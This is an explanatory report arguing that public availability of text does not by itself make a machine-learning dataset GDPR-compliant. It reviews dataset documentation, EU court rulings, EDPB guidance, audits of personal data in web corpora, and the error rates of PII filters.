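# Does using only publicly available text make a machine-learning dataset comply with the GDPR?

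## The claim, and what the GDPR asks of a text dataset

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It has applied to companies, universities, charities and public authorities since May 2018. Developers train or test machine-learning models on text datasets, which are collections of writing from sources such as web pages, PDF documents, forums and official records. The largest hold billions of documents, and much of that text contains information about people, such as names in news reports, addresses in meeting minutes and opinions in comment threads. Many developers collect only text that anyone can open without a password or payment, and some conclude that this alone satisfies the GDPR.

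### How builders state the claim

Şilcenco, Machado and colleagues (2025) make the claim most plainly in *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*. They scraped 24,361 Google Maps reviews of stores in nine European countries and kept the 10,814 that contained text. In the accompanying datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was created, they answered yes to the question about the GDPR, writing that "since only publicly available information was collected, the dataset complies with the GDPR". The same sentence appeared a year earlier in *AGB-DE* (2024), a corpus of clauses from German consumer contracts.

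Both datasheets also include the answer that the data contain no information about individuals. This is a better argument than public availability, because a dataset with nothing about people in it falls outside the GDPR whether its sources were public or secret. Şilcenco and colleagues took a step towards this by leaving out reviewers' names, while keeping the text, star rating, date and store location. Their dataset may well be harmless. But they based their claim of compliance on public availability, and another builder could do the same for text full of names.

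The datasheet question may have encouraged this answer by asking dataset creators for a legal judgment. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the questionnaire, which at first had a section on legal and ethical considerations. After outside lawyers reviewed it, Gebru and colleagues replaced the direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgments. The review corpus and the contract corpus both use the older kind of form. The datasheet for the shop reviews says that fully qualified lawyers collected the data, but the paper describes a commercial scraping service, so some of the datasheet's answers were probably carried over from an earlier one.

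*DLT-Corpus* (Hernandez Cruz, Devine and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 37,440 scientific publications, 49,023 US patent filings and 22 million Twitter/X posts about blockchain and related technology. The paper says the research complies with GDPR principles and cites Article 89, which it says contains "academic research exemptions for processing publicly available data". Article 89 covers research, but it does not mention publicly available data.

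Companies tend to be more careful. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's web material as "only information that is freely and openly accessible on the internet". It also acknowledges that training data may include personal information, and it gives legitimate interests, rather than public availability, as the legal ground for using that information.

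Some academic dataset builders reject the claim. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus built from German academic websites, warns that neither public availability nor compliance with robots.txt (a file listing which pages of a website automated programs may visit) establishes an author's consent.

### From web page to dataset

Builders usually obtain their text by web scraping, the automated extraction and storage of content from websites. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities issue joint guidance, divides the process into four steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The builder first sets collection criteria, such as all addresses ending in europa.eu or all pages in one language. A program then copies the selected pages to the builder's storage. Next, the builder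 cleans the text by removing duplicates, stray code and unwanted material. Finally, the builder filters out low-quality text and stores the rest in a usable format.

A crawler with no criteria for choosing links adds every link it finds to its list, so it can start from a handful of addresses and reach a large part of the internet. The EDPB points out that the dataset's builder then has limited knowledge of what personal data it is collecting.

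Many dataset builders start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), FineWeb-2 draws on 96 snapshots of that archive, collected between 2013 and April 2024, and contains about 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages. Its makers extracted the text, removed duplicates within each language and filtered for quality. They also masked email and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. People can ask for removal through an opt-out form.

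PDFs take more work than web pages because some are only pictures of pages. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the Allen Institute for AI crawled 238 million distinct PDFs, following robots.txt and skipping paywalled material. Language filters, spam filters and failed text extraction reduced these to 160 million, and removing duplicates left 156 million. Filters for personal data and low-quality text then left 108 million.

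The personal-data filter was based on whether each type of document was intended for public dissemination. Human annotators helped the developers decide which types were not. All of those files were accessible to a crawler that followed websites' rules, so the developers evidently did not think that everything a crawler can reach was meant for the public.

Finally, the builder decides what to release. Some publish the full text, but *RefinedGAW* consists of web addresses and descriptive data, with software that downloads the documents again from their original sites. That software could download only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. A full-text release would have kept distributing copies of many documents that users can no longer download from the source.

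### What the GDPR requires

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. A name is enough to identify someone, but information without a name also counts if someone could connect it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Hernandez Cruz and colleagues removed usernames from the social media posts in their data, but their patent records have fields for the names of inventors and of the officials who examined each application, and those names are personal data. The data subject need not have written the text, so a blog post about an identifiable neighbour contains the neighbour's personal data.

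Processing covers anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, filtering and sharing it. Deleting names with a filter is also processing. If a dataset mixes personal and other data, as almost every web corpus does, the GDPR applies to the personal part.

The duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A firm that scrapes for a client on documented instructions may be only a processor, which has narrower duties. In that case, the client is the controller.

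Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow. A controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and must collect it for a specified purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. It may use only the data the purpose requires, must keep that data accurate and secure, and may not hold it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It must also be able to demonstrate that it follows these principles, a duty known as accountability. The EDPB acknowledges that a scraper, or an organisation that obtains scraped data, may struggle to determine exactly whose data a dataset contains, but it still holds the controller to the accountability duty.

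Under Article 6, a controller needs at least one of six legal bases to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. Private AI developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which applies only if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary for it, and people's rights don't outweigh it.

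The GDPR gives some personal data stronger protection. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. A builder who collects such data needs an exception as well as a legal basis. Article 10 restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions.

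Data subjects can ask the controller what data it holds about them, obtain a copy, have errors corrected, object to the processing, and in many circumstances demand erasure. The controller must also tell them about the processing, even when it got the data from another source.

National data protection authorities, such as the CNIL in France, the Garante in Italy and the DPC in Ireland, enforce these rules. They can order a controller to stop processing or to delete data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment, under the "one-stop-shop" system. People can also go to court. When judges disagree about what the GDPR means, the EU Court of Justice decides, and its interpretation binds national courts and regulators. EDPB guidelines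 show how the authorities intend to apply the law, but a court may take another view.

The scraping guidelines are still provisional. The EDPB adopted version 1.0 on 7 July 2026, took public comments until 30 October, and in mid-November still listed only that version. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, thought major changes unlikely. The guidelines address only private organisations that scrape to train generative AI, so they do not formally cover a university's collection of shop reviews. Hengesbaugh expects parts of them to apply to scraping for other purposes, such as studying consumer sentiment. That seems right, since most of the guidance explains general GDPR rules that also bind universities.

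### Builders outside the EU, and the exemption that does not exist

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as an office or a subsidiary, wherever the computers are and wherever the data subjects live. A Dutch university that scrapes Afghan news sites therefore has duties towards the Afghans named on them. The GDPR also applies to organisations with no EU establishment if they process data about people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there.

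Builders sometimes read the GDPR's territorial scope too narrowly. *Pile of Law* (2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal texts, states in its documentation that the GDPR applies only to those who monitor the behaviour of individuals in the EU. This leaves out builders who have an establishment in the EU or offer goods or services to people there. Hengesbaugh expects authorities to treat scraping of EU sites from abroad as covered, particularly where the company has any affiliate or operation in the EU, though he notes that the EDPB's draft does not address the point directly. It is harder to say whether a builder with no presence or customers in the EU is monitoring behaviour if it crawls European pages once. Regulators have disputed a related question with the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

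No article of the GDPR exempts data because they are public. Article 2 excludes some activities, such as purely personal or household activity and police work, but it does not exclude the use of public data. The provisions that mention public data have limited effect. One exception in Article 9 covers sensitive data that the data subject has manifestly made public. Article 14 requires controllers who got data from someone other than the data subject to say whether the data came from publicly accessible sources, which would make little sense if such data were exempt. By contrast, California's consumer privacy law excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information.

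### The steps inside the claim

A dataset builder who infers GDPR compliance from public availability has to make another assumption, because public availability is a fact about where a text came from. Four different assumptions of this kind appear in dataset documentation.

One version of the claim is that public text is not personal data. *PashtoCorp* (2026), which describes a 1.25-billion-word collection of Pashto text, reports taking no personally identifiable information "beyond what appears in published news". Published news names many people, so the exception may cover more personal information than the rule excludes. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by three Spanish party leaders, takes the opposite position that politicians' public statements are still personal data.

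Another assumption is that publication implies permission. *Does online sustainability communication shape public discourse?* (2026) uses 3,197 comments from the public Facebook pages of Dutch housing associations. The researchers did not seek individual consent, and cited Article 9(2) for the view that the GDPR permits using data from publicly accessible forums "with justified cause". Article 9(2) contains no such general permission. It lists the exceptions for special categories of data, and the closest one covers only data that the data subject has manifestly made public. Hernandez Cruz and colleagues relied in part on the licence that users gave Twitter to pass their posts on to others. That kind of licence determines who may copy a user's words, but it does not give permission on behalf of other people described in them. Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (2024) notes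 that the phrase "publicly available" can itself sound as though the company has permission.

The GDPR's duty to inform people also covers public data, though some builders assume it does not. *Paying Attention to Deflections* (2024), which introduces a dataset of online comments, says that commenters "are presumably aware that their posts are public" and acknowledges that nobody had a way to tell them about the dataset. People who know their posts are public may not know that a researcher has copied them. The GDPR excuses a controller from contacting people individually where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the controller must still publish the information. In the EDPB's view, private companies should not routinely rely on this exception.

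The last assumption is that responsibility lies with the publisher. *Pile of Law* reasons that its governmental sources already follow the privacy rules of their own jurisdictions, and that the European Court of Human Rights "must already have complied". That court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has its own data protection rules. More importantly, a publisher's compliance covers only the publisher's own purpose. According to the EDPB, a scraper and a developer who reuses the scraped data are, in principle, each responsible for their own processing. *Pile of Law* also offered a way to have content taken down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility lay entirely with the publishers.

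Two of these assumptions, if true, would leave the builder with no duties under the GDPR: that public text is not personal data, in which case the GDPR would not apply, and that the publisher carries all the responsibility. The assumptions about permission and notice would not, because a builder who had both would still have to minimise the data, keep them secure and answer requests from the people concerned.

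### Five documents

Suppose a crawler collects the five documents below. Anyone can read them without logging in, and the sites' robots.txt files allow crawling.

| Document | Whom it describes | Who put it online | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | The author, who writes about her own illness under her real name | The author | Health is a special category |
| Local news report | A man convicted of a crime, named in full | A newspaper | Article 10 restricts data on convictions |
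| Council minutes in PDF | Residents who spoke at a meeting, with home addresses | The council | The residents may not know the file is online |
| Forum thread | Members writing under usernames, and people they mention | The members | Nobody gives a real name, but details may identify them |
| Company-register entry | A director, with name and business address | A public registry | The law required publication |

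A dataset builder could truthfully call all five publicly available. But only the blogger clearly chose to make information about herself public, and even her post may mention a husband or doctor who did not choose to be mentioned. Masking email and IP addresses, as FineWeb-2 does, would not remove the illness, the conviction or the home addresses.

The register entry looks the safest of the five because it is official, accurate and meant for consultation. When discussing accuracy, the EDPB recommends government registries as reliable sources. But in the same draft, it suggests that scrapers consider leaving out online directories and registers where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, because the people listed may not reasonably be aware of how accessible their data are.

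## Published information is still personal data

Information can still be personal data under the GDPR after it has been published. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", with no exception for public information, so even a fact on the front page of a newspaper can be personal data.

### The definition, element by element

"Any information" includes opinions and false statements as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them as the candidate's personal data.

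Information can "relate to" a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one of these is enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, give an example of each. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. Location data that a taxi firm collects only to plan better routes relate to the drivers through their effect, because they also show when each driver takes a break.

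Most of the disputes are over the phrase "identified or identifiable". According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name usually does this, but a combination of ordinary details can too. For example, several people on a street may be wearing black suits and several may be walking dogs, but "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person is doing both.

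A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity.

### Three rulings on information in the open

In Case C-101/01 *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that mentioning people on a web page, and identifying them by name or by details such as a phone number or hobbies, is processing of personal data. Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, had made web pages for parishioners in late 1998. The pages described the jobs and hobbies of 18 colleagues, some by full name. They also gave several colleagues' phone numbers and family circumstances, and said that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined Lindqvist 4,000 kronor (about €450), and she appealed. The CJEU refused to treat the pages as a purely personal or domestic activity.

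Lindqvist published the information herself. A dataset builder copies what others have published, which is closer to the facts of the European Court of Justice's *Satamedia* judgment (2008). Finnish law makes people's taxable income public. The company Markkinapörssi collected the records from the tax authorities and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. It also passed the data on CD-ROM to a sister company, Satamedia, which let anyone text in a name and municipality and receive that person's income for about €2. The companies removed people's data on request.

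Finland's data protection law exempted files that contained only unaltered material already published in the media. The Court held that EU law allowed no such exemption. The names and incomes were personal data, and collecting them from public documents was processing. The judges wrote that a general exception for published information "would largely deprive the directive of its effect", because a state could end the protection of any data by publishing them.

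The judges held that the companies could rely on EU law's exemptions for journalism if their sole object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The Finnish courts decided that it was not, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the companies' freedom of expression. Someone who collects text to train a model would have an even weaker case, because disclosure to the public is not usually their aim.

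The CJEU's *Google Spain and Google* (2014) dealt with crawling itself. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices naming Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper because a ministry had ordered the notices to be published, but upheld his complaint against Google.

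The Court held that collecting, storing and organising web pages that contain personal data, as Google did, is processing of personal data. This is so even if the operator treats other information the same way, and even if the data are already online and the operator leaves them unaltered. The Court rejected Google's argument that a search engine does not process personal data because it handles everything on the web without selecting personal data from the rest. Many dataset builders could make the same argument about their crawlers. The newspaper could have used robots.txt to keep search engines out, but a publisher's failure to object does not release the crawler's operator from responsibility.

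The Court based its finding that Google processed personal data on the collecting and storing, which a dataset builder also does. A builder might object that a search engine, unlike a dataset, assembles a profile of anyone whose name a user types in. The Court stressed this profiling when it explained why Google's activity could seriously affect people's privacy, but did not base its finding of processing on it.

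All three rulings interpreted the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. They still apply on this point because the GDPR kept the core of the Directive's definition of personal data and only added examples, such as location data and online identifiers.

### Usernames and indirect details

The people in these cases appeared under their own names or something close to them. Much of the web's text is by or about people the page does not name, and the leading case on such people is the CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016).

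Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions, which logged each visit along with the visitor's IP address, the number that a computer uses on the internet. Breyer's address was dynamic, so his internet provider assigned a new one each time he connected. The government could not tell from the address who he was, but the provider could. German lawyers disagreed about whether the address was therefore personal data. On an "objective" view, it was personal data for everyone as long as someone could identify Breyer. On a "relative" view, it was personal data only for those who could identify him themselves without disproportionate effort.

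The Court ruled that the address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information (summarised in European Sources Online, 2016). So a text can be personal data even if its holder lacks some of the information needed to identify someone, provided the holder could reasonably get the rest.

The additional information needed to identify someone from public text is often easy to find. The EDPB counts an ordinary web search among the means of identification, and says that if additional information is public, anyone may be able to use it. A forum member who never gives a name may mention a town in one post, an employer in another and a rare illness in a third. The EDPB also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of gathering such clues.

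A username alone may make a person identifiable. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company tracks visitors across several websites using a code derived from their devices. The visitors are identifiable to the company because it can tell them apart and show them different adverts, even though it never learns their names. A username similarly links everything a member has written on a forum, and sometimes on other sites where the member uses the same name.

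It also doesn't help a builder to say that it has no interest in identifying anyone. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. Other readers may also be more interested in identifying people. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that accused a researcher of fraud without naming them. The CJEU took account of what investigative journalists could find out, because journalists were among the release's intended readers. A dataset that anyone can download has an even wider readership.

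### When the answer depends on who holds the text

The best legal argument for a builder who removes names comes from *EDPS v SRB*, a newer case in which the Court developed the relative view. After the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. This is pseudonymisation, because someone who holds the key can still connect each comment to its author. Several authors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

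In Case C-413/23 P (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. If pseudonymisation really prevents a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments at issue, they may not be personal data in that recipient's hands. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this law defines personal data identically to the GDPR. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* raised the possibility that some pseudonymised AI training data might fall outside the GDPR, depending on who holds them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative test into Article 4(1) of the GDPR.

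A builder who strips the names from scraped pages will have difficulty relying on this ruling. Deloitte's position depended on being unable to undo the pseudonymisation, which, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains, includes being unable to attribute the comments by cross-checking them against other information. The shareholders had sent their comments to the SRB rather than posting them online. Scraped text has a public original, usually with the name still on it, so anyone can find the page by searching for a distinctive sentence from the dataset.

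The dataset of shop reviews that Şilcenco and colleagues collected from Google Maps omits reviewers' names but gives each store's location, and Google Maps displays the store's reviews beside the reviewers' account names. A reader could try to find out who wrote a review by looking for it on the store's page. A two-word review might match several people, but a long one would not. The Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The datasheet's other argument, that the data contain no information about individuals, therefore probably fails for many of the reviews that are still online.

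The argument is stronger if the original page has disappeared, as most of the originals in *RefinedGAW* had. But public archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of many deleted pages, so a dataset builder would have to check these archives as well as the live site. Some datasets come with licence terms that forbid users to re-identify anyone. The EDPB gives these terms limited weight. A means of identification that the law prohibits can normally be disregarded, but a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

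Even if the builder later pseudonymises the text successfully, the crawler first collects pages with names on them, and the builder needs a legal basis for that collection. The Court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify the commenters. Unlike a scraper, the SRB obtained its data directly from the commenters, but it is hard to see why a scraper's knowledge at the time of collection should matter less.

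### What it takes to make text anonymous

Data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The EDPB's draft proposes three tests, which update criteria that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2014.

*No Record Isolation* concerns whether the data contain a unique combination of details about a single individual. This is more likely the more details a dataset includes about each person, and prose includes so many that almost any 800-word account of an illness will be unique.

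Data fail the *No Linkage* test if someone can match them to information about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB's example of data likely to pass is a set of opinion survey answers that include no demographic details and are recorded nowhere else. Text scraped from a website has by definition been recorded elsewhere, so this is the test it is most likely to fail.

*No Inference* means that no one can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about an individual. A reader of "Green is a popular colour" might guess that Connor likes green, but that guess is based on the general population and isn't specific to Connor. Totals can reveal more. In an EDPB example, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 a year in total. If another report shows that five of them, who form one team, earn €480,000 together, the sixth must earn €70,000.

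Data that pass all three tests can safely be considered anonymous. Data may also fail a test and still be anonymous, because a record can be unique even when nobody can tell whose it is. After a failed test, the builder has to check whether the isolated or linked information actually allows someone to single out a person.

The harder requirement for a large corpus is that anonymisation must work for everyone in it. If some people remain identifiable and the builder does not handle their data separately, the EDPB would treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. Deleting names from billions of web pages is unlikely to meet that standard. The EDPB also says controllers should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable.

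### What does fall outside

The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people. Recital 27, part of the law's introductory text, lets member states make their own rules for such data, and Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. The GDPR therefore does not apply to a corpus of eighteenth-century letters, but it can apply to a newspaper archive from the 1980s, which mentions many people who may still be alive. Information about a dead person can also relate to a living one, as when an obituary mentions a hereditary disease.

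The GDPR also excludes information about companies as such, including their names, legal forms and contact details. This exclusion does not extend to information about the people who work for them or about sole traders, who are natural persons. A company's accounts may also relate to its owner if someone uses them to assess what the owner can afford.

Much public text isn't about people, such as weather reports, recipes, software manuals and descriptions of chemical processes. A dataset made only of such text, with the authors' names and any other trace of them removed, could fall outside the GDPR. The reason would be that it contained no personal data, which would still be true if the text were confidential.

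### The five documents under the definition

All five sample documents contain personal data, assuming the people in them are alive. Deleting the names would not reliably change that while the originals are online.

| Document | Whose personal data it contains | What remains without the names |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | The author's, and her husband's or doctor's if readers can work out who they are | An account of an illness, in words that lead back to the post |
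| Local news report | The convicted man's, and those of any victim or witness it identifies | The offence, the place and the date, which are enough to find the article |
| Council minutes in PDF | The residents' | Home addresses, and what each resident said |
| Forum thread | The members', and those of people they mention | Usernames, unless the builder removes them too, and the searchable text of the posts |
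| Company-register entry | The director's | The company's name, with which anyone can look up the director |

The forum thread is the least certain of the five. Someone who posted once under a throwaway name to ask about router settings may not be identifiable by any reasonable means. But a member who has discussed her divorce, job and village under one name for ten years is probably identifiable by her neighbours, even if not by the builder. A crawler collects both people's posts, and the builder cannot tell the two cases apart without reading them.

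## How much personal data public text contains and what filters remove

Datasets of billions of documents are too large to read in full, so researchers estimate how much personal data they contain by running detection software over a sample and checking some of the matches by hand. Most of their figures are minimums, because each audit covered only a few kinds of personal information and the software missed some instances of those.

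### Résumés and passports in an image dataset

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), one of the most thorough recent audits, examines DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The audit is relevant to text corpora because CommonPool also comes from Common Crawl and many of its images are of documents.

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million samples, or 0.1% of the dataset. They ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal information, on the captions and on text extracted from the images. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It also flagged email addresses in 16,000 captions and government identity numbers in 4,100. Many of these matches were wrong, because Presidio flagged random strings of digits or letters as identity and account numbers. The researchers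 therefore counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

Checking reduced the auditors' count of résumés from 3,770 candidates to 168. Of the candidates, which came from a keyword search, 3,634 images were still online, and 805 of those showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. The auditors then searched for each person online and kept only those whose details matched a public profile or news article on at least three points, such as job title, city and university. Scaling up a thousandfold gives an estimate of about 168,000 résumés of real people in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since the audit concentrated on English and left out anyone without a public profile.

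Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address. Some disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record, and some gave details of other people, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. Elsewhere in the sample, the auditors found credit cards, passports and driving licences.

CommonPool's makers used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also found a military document that showed a US social security number, and traced it to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a separate image-hosting site, so deleting the post would not have removed the image from the dataset's source.

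### What audits of text have found

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, audited the Pile, an older English-language training corpus of 383 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They searched all of it for three kinds of personal information using four detectors, then checked a sample of 250 matches from each detector. They used the share of matches that were real (the detector's precision) to estimate how many real items the corpus contains.

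| Type of information | Matches | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The audit did not measure how many items the detectors missed, and it left out European phone numbers and names. Names are probably the largest category. In a 2023 study, *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, they made up 97.3% of the personal information that Presidio detected in C4, another English web corpus.

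Some of the email addresses in the Pile come from emails that employees of the energy company Enron wrote at work. The employees did not choose to publish these emails, which became public after the company collapsed. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) matched 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in the Pile to the Enron collection.

Other kinds of corpus also contain personal data. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), the 2023 audit *What's In My Big Data?* found many phone numbers in the web corpus RedPajama, email addresses in collections of scientific papers and IP addresses in a collection of computer code.

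Newer corpora have usually been filtered before anyone audits them. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents. They found a placeholder for a masked email or IP address in 3.74% of sampled documents and a surviving email address in only 0.009%. At those rates, the whole Slovak corpus would contain about 990,000 documents with a placeholder and 2,400 with an email address that the filter missed. The filter worked very well on email addresses, but this result doesn't cover other personal data.

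In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) looked for sensitive facts about named people. They took 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl and detected names in 1.06 million of them. They then used two small language models to search these texts for the categories of information that Japanese law treats as sensitive, which overlap with the GDPR's. Both models flagged 2,373 texts, and a larger model, with some manual correction, confirmed 1,216 of them. Medical history was the most common category, with 377 texts, followed by disability with 316.

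That is about one text in 2,100, but the procedure favoured certainty over completeness. One of the small models had flagged 72,262 texts by itself. The researchers checked 100 of those and found that 11 were correctly flagged, which suggests nearly 8,000 sensitive texts in the sample. This rough estimate is more than six times the confirmed count.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the format of text. A pattern for email addresses might match a run of letters, digits or permitted symbols, followed by an @ sign and a domain name. A pattern for US phone numbers matches ten digits with the usual punctuation. The program marks every match in the text.

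Pattern matching works well for email addresses, because few other things look like one, but badly for phone numbers, because many other things are ten digits long. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) describes a scan of 1.8 million lines of Wikipedia text that produced 65 apparent email addresses and 14 apparent phone numbers, all of them false positives. The "addresses" included the computing project name folding@home, and most of the "phone numbers" were ISBNs, which identify books.

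Extra rules can remove some of these errors. Subramani and colleagues rejected numbers that were immediately followed by another digit or appeared near a mention of an ISBN or part number. They also discarded dummy numbers such as 123-456-7890 and checked that the area code existed. Their detector still flagged 2147483647, which begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. Programmers often use this number because it is the largest that some computer variables can hold.

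Names have no fixed format, so detecting them requires named-entity recognition. A trained model uses context to label each word as a person, a place, an organisation or none of these, so it can label "Paris" as a person in one sentence and a place in another. Presidio combines this method with regular expressions. Subramani and colleagues consider it slightly more accurate than regular expressions alone, but far too slow for a corpus the size of the Pile.

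Classifiers judge a whole passage or document. *Olmo 3* used this approach to filter PDFs by document type. Minamoto and colleagues trained several classifiers to recognise texts about a named person's health, disability or involvement in crime. The best scored above 0.95 on every measure on their labelled data, but a smaller share of the texts it flagged in the wider corpus were really sensitive. One likely reason is that sensitive texts made up a tenth of the labelled data but are much rarer on the web. When a filter looks for something rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

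When a filter finds personal data, the dataset's builder has to decide what to replace it with. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Common Corpus uses realistic invented values instead, so that models still learn from natural-looking text. One advantage is that a real number the filter missed is hard to pick out among the fake ones, but this also makes it harder for an auditor to count the misses. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person.

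Builders remove different kinds of data. *The German Commons* (2025) lists email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Switzerland, removed email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. They left mathematical texts and computer code unfiltered because the filter's patterns produced too many false matches there. None of these builders lists names, which is reasonable because a model trained on text without names could not learn who wrote *Hamlet* or who governs France.

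A dataset builder can also leave out whole websites. The EDPB recommends excluding sites that by their nature contain data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by children, and sites that clearly oppose scraping. Excluding a site removes phone numbers as well as the names and life stories that pattern-based filters cannot catch, but it also removes all the site's harmless pages.

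The *Apertus* developers excluded websites that had blocked AI crawlers. They checked the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English-language domains and the million other domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from the entire collection, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If they couldn't retrieve a site's robots.txt file, they kept its pages.

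### Published error rates

Recall, the counterpart of precision, is the share of the real items that a filter finds. A filter that deleted every number in a corpus would have perfect recall for phone numbers but very low precision.

Researchers have measured how much personal data several kinds of text contain and how much of it filters remove. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes a test of the detector Presidio on tutoring conversations, which contain many harmless numbers. *PIIBench* (2026) combines several existing test sets and counts a match only if the software marks exactly the right words and labels them correctly. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduces a newer detector and compares it with others, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, on legal and medical documents. The Common Corpus team measured how many of the texts containing phone numbers Presidio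 identified, before and after adding their own patterns.

| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Maths tutoring (*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*) | 25% | 75% |
| Presidio | Combined test sets, exact matches only (*PIIBench*) | 15% | 13% |
| Presidio, standard settings | Texts with phone numbers (*Common Corpus*) | Not given | 55–60% |
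| Presidio with added patterns | Texts with phone numbers (*Common Corpus*) | Not given | 85% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Legal and medical text (*GLiNER2-PII*) | 25–27% | 64–67% |
| GLiNER2-PII | Legal and medical text (*GLiNER2-PII*) | Not given | 68–72% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the tests use different texts, categories and definitions of a correct match. The definition matters a great deal. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a widely used test set under stricter rules about context. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, they removed between 59% and 86% of the items that either set of labels counted as personal information. One removed item was the "passport number" in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which never mentions a passport. A detector that ignored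 that string would score worse under the old labels than under the new ones.

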